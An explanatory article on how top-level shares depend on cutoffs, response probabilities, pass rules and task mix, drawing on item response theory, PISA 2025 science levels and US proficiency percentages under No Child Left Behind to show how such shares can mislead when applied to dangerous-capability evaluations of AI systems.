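# The share of AI systems in the top capability level as a measure of dangerous capability

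## What levels, cutoffs and shares are

The top-level share is the percentage of tested students or AI systems that testers place in the highest level of a scale, or in the highest levels combined. School surveys such as PISA routinely report it. PISA is a test of 15-year-olds that the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs in dozens of school systems. The OECD's *Student performance in PISA 2025* reports that 7.2% of students across OECD countries reached the top two levels in science. Some reports on AI now give similar figures for AI systems, covering abilities that could enable severe harm.

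If a report puts 30% of AI systems at the highest level of a dangerous capability, how much the reader learns depends on three things the percentage doesn't show: what a system had to do to reach that level, which tasks it was given, and which other systems the evaluators tested.

### Tasks, systems and a common scale

A task is one question or assignment on a test, which the tester scores as a success or a failure. Psychologists call it an "item". The *Assessment Glossary* from NCME, the US professional body for educational measurement, applies that word to everything from a written question to a practical exercise. A student's task might be to interpret a graph, and an AI system's might be to break into a computer network.

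An AI evaluation tests a system, meaning an AI model together with the tools and software that the evaluators give it. The same model may fail a task when it can only write text and solve it once it can run code. For this reason, some definitions of advanced AI cover systems as well as models, including the one in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for outside inspection of AI companies. Results also depend on elicitation, the effort that evaluators put into getting a system to perform at its best. Better instructions, more time or a second attempt can raise a score, so a system may fail because it lacks the ability or because the evaluators put in too little effort.

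Ability and difficulty are the estimated positions of a test-taker and a task on a common scale. Nobody observes either directly, so statisticians estimate both together from the pattern of successes and failures. They infer that a task is hard if only the strongest test-takers solve it, and that a test-taker has high ability if they solve hard tasks. Jo and Wilson (2026) argue in *Position* that AI benchmarks are also inferences about capability, though people often mistake them for direct measurements.

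Item response theory is the branch of statistics that links the two positions to the chance of success. Its simplest model is

P(success) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(ability − difficulty)))

where exp is the exponential function. Only the gap between ability and difficulty matters. When the gap is zero, exp(0) is 1 and the chance of success is one half. When ability is one unit above difficulty, exp(−1) is about 0.37, and 1/1.37 gives 73%. One unit below, the chance is 27%.

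The unit is the logit, the natural logarithm of the odds of success. A 73% chance of success means odds of about 2.7 to 1, and the natural logarithm of 2.7 is roughly 1, so this is about one logit. Each further logit multiplies the odds by about 2.7, so the chance is 88% at two logits and 95% at three. The chance never reaches 100% or falls to zero.

Testing programmes often extend the simple model by multiplying the gap by each task's discrimination, a number that controls how sharply the chance of success rises with ability. In the simple model, two systems that solve the same number of tasks on the same test get the same ability estimate. With discrimination included, their estimates can differ because some tasks count for more than others, as Jo and Wilson point out. They also doubt the assumption in all such models that failures are random noise. An AI system can fail a task in one phrasing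 and solve it in another, which is not noise in the usual sense.

### From a scale to levels

An invented example will help with the remaining terms. Three systems, A, B and C, have abilities of 0, 1 and 2 logits. Six tasks have difficulties from −2 to 3. The simple formula then gives these chances of success on a single try:

| System (ability) | Task 1 (−2) | Task 2 (−1) | Task 3 (0) | Task 4 (1) | Task 5 (2) | Task 6 (3) |
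|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (0) | 88% | 73% | 50% | 27% | 12% | 5% |
| B (1) | 95% | 88% | 73% | 50% | 27% | 12% |
| C (2) | 98% | 95% | 88% | 73% | 50% | 27% |

A level, also called a band or tier, is the part of the scale between two cutoffs, with a description of what test-takers there can do. Here the evaluators might make tasks 1 and 2 the basic level, tasks 3 and 4 the middle, and tasks 5 and 6 the top.

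A cutoff is the lowest score in a level. A test-taker who scores a hundredth of a logit below it belongs to the next level down, although no test could reliably distinguish that test-taker from one exactly on the cutoff.

The data alone don't determine where a cutoff should go. The National Research Council's *Measuring Literacy* (2005), a review of how US surveys sorted adults into reading levels, describes a range of methods for setting cutoffs and concludes that all of them depend on judgment. In the bookmark method, for example, a panel of experts receives the tasks in order of difficulty and places a bookmark between the hardest task a borderline test-taker would probably get right and the easiest one that person would probably get wrong.

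The response probability is the chance of success that testers require before they count a test-taker as able to do a task. PISA uses 62% to describe its levels. In the example, suppose the top level begins at the ability that gives a system the required chance of success on task 5, the easier of the two top-level tasks. With a response probability of 50%, the cutoff is 2 logits. C just reaches it, so the top-level share is one in three. With 62%, the cutoff rises by the logarithm of 0.62/0.38, which is 0.49, and no system reaches it. With 25%, the cutoff falls to 0.9 logits, and both B and C reach it. Changing only the response probability can therefore move the share from zero to two thirds.

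Real surveys show the same effect. The 1992 National Adult Literacy Survey in the United States used a response probability of 80%, which put slightly more than 20% of adults in the lowest level. The National Research Council reports that a reanalysis using 50% put only 9% there, though every adult kept the same score. Writing a letter about an error on a credit card bill was a Level 3 task at 80% and a Level 2 task at 50%. The dispute in that case was about the lowest level, but a stricter response probability raises every cutoff, so fewer test-takers reach the highest level too.

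The council also warns against the common mistake of thinking that people in a level can do its tasks and people below it cannot. In the table, the 50% rule puts A in the middle level, but A still solves task 5 about one time in eight.

Many AI evaluations don't estimate an ability. According to Jo and Wilson, nearly all evaluations report simple aggregates, such as the average rate of correct answers. A pass rule then turns these results into levels. It may require one success in ten tries, or success on most tasks, and the choice can greatly affect the share of systems in the top level. If each of the three systems gets ten independent tries at task 5 and needs only one success, A passes unless it fails all ten times. The chance of that is 0.88 to the tenth power, or about 28%, so A passes with a probability of 72%, B with 96%, and C almost certainly. If the rule requires six successes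 in ten, C passes with a probability of 38%, B with 3%, and A practically never. The most likely result is therefore that 100% of systems reach the top level under the lenient rule and 0% under the strict one.

Finally, a test or level has a task mix, which is the set of tasks it contains and their proportions by difficulty and kind. C's average success over the six tasks is 72%. If the evaluators replace tasks 1, 2 and 3 with three tasks as hard as task 6, C's average falls to 38%. Under a pass rule of 60% average success, C would be in the top level on the original test but not on the new one.

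An ability estimate can correct for this because it accounts for each task's difficulty, but it can't correct for tasks of the wrong kind. If all six tasks are about programming, the estimate won't measure knowledge of biology. *Frontier AI Auditing* raises the possibility that a system trained on specialised data could do badly on a general benchmark and still be dangerous in one field.

### The best system, the share of systems and the success rate

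The US standards institute NIST cautions in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (2026) that common ways of reporting benchmark results can conflate different notions of performance. Three quantities are especially easy to confuse here, partly because all of them can be written as percentages.

Test results can describe three different things. The first is how well the best system does. In the example, the best system is C, which solves task 5 half the time and task 6 about a quarter of the time. The second is the share of systems that pass a cutoff, which is one in three with the 50% rule. The third is how often a given system succeeds, such as A's 12% on task 5. A bare "30% on a biology test" could mean that three systems in ten passed, that one system solved 30% of the tasks, or that one system solved a single task in 30% of its tries.

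The top-level share and the best system's ability can change independently. If a new system with an ability of 5 logits replaces C, the best system's chance of succeeding at task 6 rises from 27% to 88%, but the top-level share is still one in three. If the evaluators instead add seven weak systems to the original list, the share falls from 33% to 10%, though the best system is as capable as before. Counting two near-identical versions of C as separate systems in the original list would raise the share to 50% without any new ability.

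The meaning of a success rate also depends on how many attempts are possible. A rate of 12% is low for a single attempt, but a user who can try ten times and recognise a success has the 72% chance worked out above. Retrying is easier for some tasks than others. A program can be run again at once, while a failed laboratory experiment wastes materials and perhaps weeks.

### Dangerous capabilities and capability thresholds

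A dangerous capability is an ability that could enable severe harm, such as helping to make a biological weapon or carrying out a major cyberattack. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* (2026), from the Washington research institute CSIS, describes a skill as dangerous when it weakens a barrier between a particular actor and a particular harm. The same system may therefore be far more dangerous when used by a trained virologist with a laboratory than by a beginner without one.

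In one biology study that CSIS describes, non-experts with a leading AI model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a workable protocol for recovering a virus, compared with non-experts who had only the internet. On the scale used above, that is a gain of about one and a half logits. A person with a 20% chance unaided would have a 54% chance with the model. But in a laboratory trial with 153 people, access to models from mid-2025 made no significant difference to whether participants completed the several stages of the work. Those models are well behind the best of late 2026, so the trial is weak evidence about current ones. It still shows why a high level on a test of written protocols doesn't establish that a model can help produce a pathogen.

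A capability threshold is a level of dangerous capability at which a developer or regulator has said that stronger safeguards are required. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a policy in which the AI company Anthropic uses the term this way. Under that policy, reaching the threshold signals a meaningful rise in risk under the existing safeguards and a need to upgrade them. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by the evaluation group METR, quotes OpenAI's "High" threshold for biology and chemistry. A model reaches this threshold if it can give people with only basic technical training meaningful help that enables them to create a known biological or chemical threat. The help has to go beyond what they could have managed with the tools available in 2021.

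A threshold of this sort describes in words something that could happen outside a test, whereas a cutoff is a point on the test's scale. Someone has to decide which test results would show that a system has reached the threshold. The threshold applies to each system separately, so any system that can give such help has crossed it, whether the top-level share that month is 3% or 90%.

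## PISA 2025 science: how students are placed in levels

PISA estimates each student's position on a continuous scale and assigns a level based on that position. To place a student in Level 5, it doesn't check whether the student passed Levels 1 to 4 or count how many Level 5 tasks the student solved. A student may see only a few of those tasks.

*PISA 2025*, the Danish national report (Beuchert, Christensen et al., 2026), describes a pool of several hundred tasks covering science, mathematics, reading and two further subjects. Each student has two hours to work on a selection from one or two subjects. Two students may have few tasks in common, so counting correct answers would partly measure who got the easier selection. The statistical model avoids this problem by accounting for the difficulty of each student's tasks. The design gives accurate figures for whole populations and large groups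 but not for individuals, so students and schools never receive their own results. The 7.2% in the top two levels is therefore an estimate of the share of the student population above a certain point on the scale.

When the OECD describes students at a level as able to do most tasks at that level, it means they are expected to succeed on most of them. A student exactly at the bottom of Level 5 has about a 52% chance of success on a typical Level 5 task. Given four such tasks, that student would get at most one right more than a quarter of the time, despite being at Level 5.

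### Where the 62% comes from

The OECD's *Proficiency Scale Construction* (2014), a chapter of the technical report on PISA 2012, explains how the programme arrived at its levels. The data showed no natural breaks in the scale, so the designers started by deciding what "being at a level" should mean. They wanted students at a level, including those at the bottom of it, to be more likely than not to succeed on its tasks. A student at the bottom of a level should therefore expect to get at least half the answers right on a test whose tasks are spread evenly across the level.

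This condition determines the lowest response probability (RP) that PISA can use. In the simple formula given earlier, a student at the same point on the scale as a task has a 50% chance of solving it. PISA instead places each task at the point where a student has the required chance, RP, of solving it.

Suppose a level is x logits wide. The easiest task in the level is at the bottom, next to the weakest student, who has a chance of RP on it. The hardest task is at the top and is x logits harder. The curve that links ability to success is symmetrical around 50%, so the student's average over the whole level is exactly 50% when the task in the middle is a coin toss. The easiest task is then x/2 logits easier than a coin toss, and the student's chance on it is exp(x/2) / (1 + exp(x/2)). If RP were lower than this, every task in the level would be harder for the student and the average would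 drop below one half. This gives the rule:

RP ≥ exp(x/2) / (1 + exp(x/2))

PISA's levels are about 0.8 logits wide. Since exp(0.4) is about 1.49, the minimum response probability is 1.49/2.49, or 60%. PISA uses 62%, which leaves a small margin. The designers wanted one value for all subjects, though the levels differ somewhat in width between them, and 62% satisfies the rule for any level up to about 0.97 logits wide. Levels two logits wide would require at least 73%.

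The OECD works through the 0.8-logit case for students at the two ends of a level:

| Student's position | Easiest task in the level | Hardest task in the level | Average over the level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bottom of the level | 62% | 42% | 52% |
| Top of the level | 78% | 62% | 70% |

A student on the boundary between two levels can expect to solve about 70% of the tasks in the lower level and 52% of those in the higher one.

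A response probability of 50% would break the rule. With levels of the same width, a student at the bottom of a level would have a 50% chance of success on its easiest task and a 31% chance on its hardest. The average would be about 40%, so the student would fail most of the level's tasks.

PISA's designers chose the 62% response probability, so it is not a finding about students. The OECD calls both the choice of a success rate and the division into levels "essentially arbitrary". It compares levels to units of length, where the difference between 1 metre and 1.5 metres is only a matter of degree. The width of a level, the response probability and the expected success of the weakest student in the level are linked, so choosing any two fixes the third. If the designers had wanted the weakest student in a level to solve two thirds of its tasks, they would have needed a response probability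 of about 75%, and fewer students would have reached the top levels.

The descriptions of the levels also depend on judgment. Subject experts examine each task and list the skills it requires. Statisticians estimate the tasks' difficulties in a field trial, and the two groups look for skills that cluster in the same part of the scale. They then revise the result using data from the main survey. In mathematics in 2012, the easiest tasks mostly asked students to find information in a table or graph, while the hardest required several steps and some creativity. Each description summarizes the tasks that fell between two cutoffs, so a different mix of tasks could have produced a different description.

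### The top level has no ceiling

The derivation assumes that a level has an upper and a lower limit. The highest level has only a lower limit, so the claim that even the weakest students in a level can do half its tasks doesn't strictly apply there.

The 2012 mathematics test shows how large the difference can be. Level 6 began at 669 points, and each level below it was about 62 points wide, which works out at 78 points per logit. Four of the sample tasks the OECD published were at Level 6. A student who had only just reached that level had a slightly better than even chance on each of the three tasks between 687 and 702 points, but about a 15% chance on the fourth, a revolving-door geometry question at 840 points.

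The OECD does not see the lack of an upper limit on Level 6 as much of a problem, because extremely able students can presumably do at least what the Level 6 description covers. That is a fair defence of the share, which only counts who is above the cutoff. But for the same reason, the share can't distinguish students who have just reached Level 6 from those far beyond it, just as the share in the earlier example stayed the same when a much stronger system replaced C.

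### The cutoffs and shares in 2025

In PISA 2025 science, Level 5 began at 633 points and Level 6 at 708. The OECD average was 482. The table combines these cutoffs with the percentages for OECD countries in the UK government's *PISA 2025 national report for England*.

| Level in science | Begins at | Students across OECD countries |
|---|---|---|
| Levels 5 and 6 | 633 (Level 6: 708) | 7% |
| Level 4 | 559 | 17% |
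| Level 3 | 484 | 25% |
| Level 2 | 410 | 25% |
| Below Level 2 | – | 26% |

A student with the average score is two points short of Level 3. On average across OECD countries, a student needed 610 points to be in the top tenth, which is 23 points short of Level 5.

According to the OECD, students in the top two levels can work with theories, complex data and several sources at once, compare alternative designs for an investigation, and detect flawed interpretations. Students at Level 6 can also do this in unfamiliar settings. But the main chapter gives only a combined figure for the two levels, 7.2%. The separate figures are in the detailed tables in *Annex B1. Results for countries and economies*.

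Merging Levels 5 and 6 makes a large difference because most of the students in the combined group are at Level 5. In 2018 only 0.8% of students across OECD countries reached Level 6 in science, and the figure for 2025 is probably also around 1%. For the same students and the same answers, the top-level share is therefore about 7% if "top" means Levels 5 and 6, about 1% if it means Level 6 alone, and 24% if it also includes Level 4. The pattern is the same in Denmark, where Beuchert and colleagues report that 4.8% of students were in the top two levels in 2025, with about 4% at Level 5, which leaves roughly 1% or less at Level 6.

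The share of students in the top levels also depends on how widely scores vary, which an average doesn't show. Estonia averaged 527 points in science and England averaged 516, but the UK government reports that 14% of pupils in England reached the top two levels, compared with 11% in Estonia. Scores were more spread out in England, where the gap between the 90th and 10th percentiles was 274 points, compared with 230 in Estonia. England therefore had a larger share of pupils at both extremes, with 16% below Level 2 compared with 10% in Estonia.

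### What a different response probability would do

Changing the response probability moves every task on the scale but leaves students' scores the same. If each level keeps the same tasks, its cutoff moves with them.

The levels in science are about 74.5 points wide. If that corresponds to 0.8 logits, one logit is about 93 points. A task that a student has a 62% chance of solving is 0.49 logits easier than one the student has a 50% chance of solving. Requiring a 50% chance instead of 62% would therefore lower every cutoff by 46 points, and Level 5 would begin at 587. Requiring 80% would raise the cutoffs by 0.90 logits, or 84 points, and Level 5 would begin at 717, above the present start of Level 6.

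To turn cutoffs into shares, the calculation also needs the distribution of scores. Beuchert and colleagues give 99 points as the OECD standard deviation, a measure of how far scores typically lie from the average. That is the average spread within countries. The countries' averages differ from each other as well, which brings the spread of the combined group to about 103 points. A normal curve with an average of 482 and a standard deviation of 103 puts 7.1% of students at 633 points or above, very close to the 7.2% that the OECD reports. The same curve gives the following illustrative shares:

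| Required chance of success | Level 5 would begin at | Share at Level 5 or 6 | Level 6 would begin at | Share at Level 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 587 | 15% | 662 | 4% |
| 62% (PISA's rule) | 633 | 7% | 708 | 1.4% |
| 80% | 717 | 1% | 792 | 0.1% |

These figures are illustrations, not PISA results. The normal curve probably puts too many students at the far end, since it gives 1.4% for Level 6, while the real figure in 2018 was 0.8%. The effect is still large. Moving from 50% to 80% cuts the share in the top two levels from about one student in seven to about one in ninety. Depending on that choice and on whether the top level is merged or separate, the share in the top level ranges from 15% to 0.1%, with no change in how much science the students know.

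The calculation also assumes that all tasks move by the same amount. That holds in the simple model, but not in models that also give each task its own discrimination. Greiff, Diedrich and colleagues include such a model in the glossary of *Bildung im Spannungsfeld von Innovation und Transformation*, the German national report on PISA 2025. If a student has an even chance of solving each of two tasks, one with a discrimination of 1.5 and the other of 0.7, the student would need 0.9 logits more ability to have an 80% chance on the first and 2 logits more on the second. The tasks have the same position under a 50% rule but are more than a logit apart under an 80% rule. Changing the response probability can therefore move tasks from one level to another, and experts would then have to rewrite the descriptions of what students at each level can do.

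### The same labels on different scales

PISA 2025 included a new test of computational problem solving, in which students build and debug programs and experiment with computer models. Its scale also runs up to Level 6, and the OECD again calls students at Levels 5 and 6 top performers. According to the OECD, 26% of students across its member countries reached those levels, almost four times the share in science.

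The two tests have separate scales and cutoffs, so the gap between the shares of students at the top levels doesn't show that 15-year-olds are much better at computational problem solving than at science. The average was 500 points in computational problem solving and 482 in science, but this difference explains only a little of the gap. On the normal curve used above, raising the science average to 500 would lift the share at Level 5 or 6 from 7% to about 10%.

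Most of the rest comes from where Level 5 begins. The OECD mentions six school systems whose average scores in computational problem solving fall within Levels 2 to 5. Macao has the highest of these averages, 572 points, so Level 5 on this scale must begin at 572 or lower. Level 5 in science begins at 633, where a student with 572 points is in the lower part of Level 4.

The tests also differ in what students have to do. In computational problem solving, students work through two long units with tutorials, examples and feedback, so their results partly reflect how well they learn during the test. Within countries, the correlation between scores in this test and in science is 0.76 on average, lower than the 0.88 between science and mathematics. This is still strong, and students who do well in one usually do well in the other. But a correlation contains no information about cutoffs. Adding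 50 points to every student's score in one subject would greatly increase the share of students in that subject's top level and leave the correlation unchanged.

Even within science, scores on different parts of the test can't be compared directly. Pupils in Scotland averaged 493 points in environmental science and 486 in explaining phenomena scientifically. The Scottish Government's *Programme for International Student Assessment 2025* warns that this doesn't show they are better at environmental science, because each scale is based on its own questions and has its own international distribution. The same caution applies to comparing PISA's levels with those on the OECD's five-level scales for AI, where Level 5 means something different.

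Conversely, two organisations can use the same PISA scores but count different shares of students as good enough at science, because they draw the line in different places. The OECD treats Level 2 as the baseline and reports that 74% of students across its member countries reach it. ACER, the Australian Council for Educational Research, uses Australia's National Proficient Standard and finds that 49% of students across the OECD meet it, which equals the share at Level 3 or above.

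### Why the shares are still comparable

Governments still pay attention to the figures because most of the arbitrary choices stay the same from one country to the next. An arbitrary cutoff can support a fair comparison. For example, a height of 180 centimetres has no special meaning, but it can be used to compare the share of tall people in two countries. The comparison works only if the groups are representative, the scale is the same, and the difference is larger than the likely error.

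PISA puts a lot of effort into testing a representative sample of pupils. In England, it chose schools to represent different regions, school types and levels of past attainment, then drew 40 pupils at random from each school. The UK government reports that 5,619 pupils from 183 schools took part. Statisticians weighted the results to correct for groups that were over- or underrepresented. PISA also sets minimum response rates of 85% of schools and 80% of pupils in those schools. England reached 90% and 83%, although the school rate would have been 78% without replacements for schools that declined.

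The United Kingdom, not counting Scotland, excluded 7.6% of its sample, above the OECD's target of 5%, though the OECD accepted the data. Within participating schools in England, the pupils who didn't take the test were slightly more likely to have qualified for free school meals and to receive support for special educational needs. If such pupils tend to score lower, their absence raises England's top-level share a little. Samplers can identify these gaps only because there is a definite number of 15-year-olds in school, and they can compare those who took the test with those who didn't. Evaluators have no comparable register of AI systems to sample from.

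Placing students from different rounds on the same scale requires giving them some of the same tasks. Beuchert and colleagues explain that many tasks return from one round to the next, which is why PISA keeps most of them secret. The science scale dates from 2006, when the OECD set the average at 500 points and the standard deviation at 100. The cutoffs of 633 and 708 have not changed since. Resetting the average to 500 in every round would have hidden the fall to 482, and the top-level share would only show how students compared with others tested in the same year. Even on a fixed scale, the share isn't necessarily a good measure of change, as the American debate about the percentage of proficient students shows.

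Linking the 2025 results to earlier ones depends more on the repeated tasks than before, because the content of the science test changed. The Scottish Government lists four major revisions, including a new competency in researching and evaluating scientific information and a new component on the environment. These changes may have helped students who are good at judging sources and somewhat disadvantaged those whose strength is explaining physical processes. Linking through old tasks keeps the units of the scale constant, but it can't guarantee that the scale measures quite the same skills as in 2015.

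Translation causes a similar problem when comparing countries. The UK government cites research suggesting that some PISA tasks have not worked the same way in every country and language, and advises particular caution when comparing countries that speak different languages. A task that is harder in Finnish than in English would make Finnish students look weaker than they are. If it were one of the test's harder tasks, it would matter most for students near the top cutoffs.

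PISA estimates the error in each share. Part of the error comes from testing a sample of students instead of all of them, and part from the test itself, since a student may misread a question or be poorly motivated that day. For a simple random sample of 5,619 students, a share of 13.5% would have a standard error of just under half a percentage point. The real error is larger because PISA samples students by school, and students at the same school tend to resemble each other. The OECD finds that 31% of the variation in science scores within its member countries lies between schools, so testing another student at the same school adds less information than testing one at a new school.

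Some differences between countries are therefore not statistically significant. England's share of pupils at Level 5 or above, 14%, is not significantly different from Australia's 12%, but it is significantly higher than Canada's 11%. The Scottish Government treats Scotland's 7.9% as significantly higher than the 5.8% in Wales, but not as different from the OECD average of 7.2%. With thousands of pupils in each sample, PISA can usually detect a gap of two or three percentage points in the top-level share, but not one of less than a point.

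## US schools: what the percentage of proficient students hides

PISA can compare countries because it measures all students on the same scale with the same cutoffs. Under the No Child Left Behind Act of 2001, the United States judged schools by a similar percentage, but each state chose its own test and cutoff. Schools that repeatedly had too few students above the cutoff faced sanctions, including closure.

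Section 1111 of the act, *State Plans*, required every state to describe at least three levels: basic, proficient and advanced. The percentage of proficient students was a top-level share for the two highest levels combined. States had to raise it to 100% within 12 years, by 2014. Until then, they set a minimum percentage that applied to each school as a whole and separately to groups of its students, such as poor students and students with disabilities. A group below the minimum could still pass if the percentage of its students who were not proficient fell by a tenth in a year and the group improved on a second measure, such as the graduation rate.

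### How the same gain produces different percentages

The testing expert Andrew Ho (2008) argued in *The problem with “proficiency”* that the percentage of proficient students gives a limited and unrepresentative picture of score trends, of gaps between groups and of changes in those gaps. The problem arises even if the test is excellent and everyone agrees on the cutoff.

A student's gain changes the percentage only if it carries the student across the cutoff. If everyone gains the same small amount, the students who cross are those who started less than that amount below it. The effect on the percentage is therefore roughly

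rise in the percentage ≈ gain × density at the cutoff

where density is the share of students per unit of the scale at that point. On a normal curve, with scores measured in standard deviations, the density is 0.40 at the average, 0.24 one standard deviation away from it and 0.05 two away. The table shows what happens when every student gains 0.2 standard deviations.

| Group's average before the gain | Proficient before | Gain × density | Proficient after |
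|---|---|---|---|
| At the cutoff | 50% | 8 points | 58% |
| 1 standard deviation below | 16% | 5 points | 21% |
| 2 standard deviations below | 2.3% | 1 point | 3.6% |

The exact rises are 7.9, 5.3 and 1.3 percentage points, because the density of students at the proficiency cutoff changes a little as the group's scores rise. All three groups improved equally, but the percentage of proficient students makes the first seem to have improved about six times as much as the last.

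A steady gain can also look unsteady. If the group in the last row kept gaining 0.2 standard deviations a year, its percentage would rise by 1 point in the first year, by 8 in the tenth and by 1 again in the twentieth. Anyone who saw only the percentage might conclude that the schools had a breakthrough and then stagnated. Likewise, the share of AI systems in the top level will rise quickly when many systems are just below the cutoff and slowly when few are, even if the systems improve at a constant rate.

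The act's exception for improving groups had a similar flaw, because it required the largest gains from the groups that were furthest behind. A group with 40% of its students proficient had to reach 46%, which takes a gain of 0.15 standard deviations if scores follow a normal curve. A group at 5% had to reach 14.5%, which takes a gain of 0.59, nearly four times as much. A group at 80% needed a gain of only 0.07.

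### Gaps that widen or narrow with the cutoff

Comparing two groups makes matters worse, because the cutoff usually falls at a different point in each group's distribution. Suppose the averages of two groups are one standard deviation apart, both groups have the same spread, and every student in both gains 0.2 standard deviations. The real distance between the groups stays the same. The gap in percentages depends on the cutoff:

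| Cutoff | Higher group proficient | Lower group proficient | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low (2 standard deviations below the higher group's average) | 97.7% → 98.6% | 84.1% → 88.5% | 13.6 → 10.1 |
| Halfway between the two averages | 69.1% → 75.8% | 30.9% → 38.2% | 38.3 → 37.6 |
| High (1 standard deviation above the higher group's average) | 15.9% → 21.2% | 2.3% → 3.6% | 13.6 → 17.6 |

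The same state could report that the gap had shrunk by a quarter if it used the low cutoff, but would have to report that it had grown by more than a quarter if it used the high one. The Shanker Institute, a US education policy institute, considers proficiency rates a poor way to present trends and an even worse way to measure changes in achievement gaps.

If scores follow a normal curve, a statistician can undo the distortion by converting each percentage back into standard deviations. In all three rows, the gap is then one standard deviation both before and after. But the American Institutes for Research (2021), a research organisation, points out that score distributions are usually not normal, which makes the percentage even more misleading and the correction unreliable.

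### The states' cutoffs on one scale

All this assumes a fixed cutoff, but under the act there were dozens, on state tests that had no common scale. *Mapping 2005 State Proficiency Standards Onto the NAEP Scales* (National Center for Education Statistics, 2007) compared the cutoffs using the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), a federal test that samples of students take in every state. If 86% of a state's students are proficient on the state's own test, the NAEP equivalent of the state's cutoff is the score that 86% of its students reach on NAEP.

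In fourth-grade reading (ages nine to ten, roughly), the proficiency cutoffs of 32 states ranged from 161 points in Mississippi to 234 in Massachusetts. Mississippi reported that 88% of its students were proficient, and Massachusetts 48%. If each state had used the other's cutoff, the figures would have been about 23% in Mississippi and 97% in Massachusetts, assuming normally distributed scores with a standard deviation of 38 points, close to the national figure. In eighth-grade mathematics, the cutoffs spanned 81 points. Tennessee counted 88% of its students as proficient, and Missouri 15%.

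The center found a correlation of −0.88 between the mapped cutoffs and the reported percentages in fourth-grade reading. This correlation is partly a product of the method, which calculates each cutoff from the reported percentage, so that a higher percentage automatically gives a lower cutoff for the same students. The cutoffs also varied much more than states' average scores, which is better evidence that they mattered. In a statement released with the study, Mark Schneider (2007), then the center's commissioner, noted that the cutoffs spanned 73 points, while the average scores of the highest- and lowest-scoring states differed by only 27.

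The mapping is approximate. State tests differ from NAEP in content and format, and a state might set a low cutoff because it defines proficiency as minimum competence. The center also lacked data for some states and schools. It still thought these problems were highly unlikely to produce so wide a range.

Changing the cutoff can also reverse a trend. In Arkansas, the share of fourth-graders proficient in reading fell from 62% in 2003 to 53% in 2005, while the NAEP equivalent of the state's cutoff rose from 206 to 217 points. If we again assume a normal curve, these figures suggest that the students' average NAEP score stayed level or rose slightly. The comparison is rough because the schools in the two analyses differed, but most of the fall probably came from the stricter cutoff.

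*The Proficiency Delusion*, which Schneider (2010) wrote after leaving office, compares state test and NAEP results in 18 large urban districts. On average, 67% of the districts' fourth-graders were proficient in mathematics on the state tests, but only 24% were on NAEP. In Detroit, more than 70% were proficient on the state test and 3% on NAEP. In the 11 districts with results for both 2007 and 2009, the percentage of proficient students rose by an average of 10 points on the state tests and 4 points on NAEP.

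The density argument explains little of that last difference. With 67% of students above the state cutoffs and 24% above NAEP's, an improvement in scores that raised the NAEP share by 4 percentage points would raise the state share by about 5. Schools may have prepared students specifically for their own state's test, or states may have made their tests easier. Schneider also found almost no relationship between the districts' rankings by gains on the two tests, though 11 districts are too few to support a firm conclusion.

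The cutoffs have since moved closer together, but not steadily. The National Center for Education Statistics put the range in fourth-grade reading at 76 points in 2013, about twice the standard deviation of students' scores. *Mapping State Proficiency Standards Onto the NAEP Scales* (Yee and Cramer, 2026) puts it at 38 points in 2019 and 49 in 2022. Most states have also become stricter. Among the 48 states with comparable data (counting the District of Columbia as a state), the number with a cutoff below NAEP's "Basic" level fell from 26 in 2013 to 2 in 2022. According to Education Next, a journal that grades state standards, the average gap between state and NAEP proficiency rates shrank from 35 percentage points in 2005 to 9 in 2017. Both tests assess students from the same states, so changes in how much students learned can't explain most of that drop.

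### Students just below the cutoff

Schools judged by the percentage of students who are proficient can raise it fastest by helping the students closest to the cutoff, rather than by raising everyone's scores equally.

In Blagg's interview *Growth and Consequences* (2011), Ho gave the example of a test with a cutoff of 30 points out of 50. Teachers with little time or money who need as many students as possible to score 30 may concentrate on those just below it. A school that raises very weak students almost to the cutoff gets no credit and may still face sanctions. A strong student's score can drop a long way without affecting the school's result, as long as it stays above 30.

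*Left Behind by Design* (Neal and Schanzenbach, 2010) provides indirect evidence, from test scores rather than classroom observation, that teachers focused on students near the cutoff. It covers the Chicago public schools after the No Child Left Behind Act took effect in 2002 and after a similar local reform in 1996. Both times, reading and mathematics scores rose noticeably among students in the middle of the distribution but not among the weakest. That alone doesn't prove that teachers were aiming at the cutoff, since the weakest students may be the hardest to help. But the required standard also varied between grades and years, and the results suggest that teachers shifted their attention to whichever students were near the current standard.

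The law also gave states a reason to keep their cutoffs low. Rothstein, Jacobsen and Wilder argued in *“Proficiency for All” Is an Oxymoron* (2006) that no standard can both challenge typical students and be within everyone's reach. They estimated that 60% of students in Taiwan, the top scorer in a 1991 mathematics comparison, would have scored below NAEP's "Proficient" level. They expected more states to lower their standards if the law kept requiring 100% proficiency. Congress dropped that requirement when it replaced the law in 2015.

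### When the percentage is useful, and what to report with it

Even critics see a use for the percentage. The American Institutes for Research describe it as a clear measure of how many students are above a cutoff at one point in time. An average doesn't show how many students are below the cutoff. Suppose two schools both average 250 points, with standard deviations of 20 and 40, and students need 230 points to follow the next year's lessons. If scores are normally distributed, 16% of students in the first school and 31% in the second are not ready. A head teacher needs those percentages to plan extra classes.

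This defence depends on the cutoff meaning something outside the test. Schneider thought a demanding national cutoff would meet that condition well enough, and proposed one that states could exceed but not undercut. He argued that parents in Detroit would see their schools quite differently if they knew that 3% of students were proficient by NAEP's standard. A shocking figure can prompt reform, but it doesn't show that the cutoff is in the right place. Rothstein and colleagues describe how panels of judges set NAEP's own cutoffs by giving opinions on which questions students should get right, without having to check those opinions against students' performance. Yee and Cramer note that NAEP's levels still have trial status, and that its "Proficient" level does not mean performing at grade level. The Illinois Association of School Boards similarly warns boards not to read the percentage of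 students who are proficient under that state's new cutoffs as the percentage at grade level.

To measure change, Ho mainly recommends looking at the whole distribution of scores. A report could give the average and the spread along with the percentage, or the scores at several points, such as the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles. That would show whether the weakest students had improved even if none of them had reached the cutoff. Rothstein and colleagues suggest setting goals the same way. For example, future students at the 15th percentile would have to do as well as students at the 25th do today, and those at the 65th as well as students at the 75th do today.

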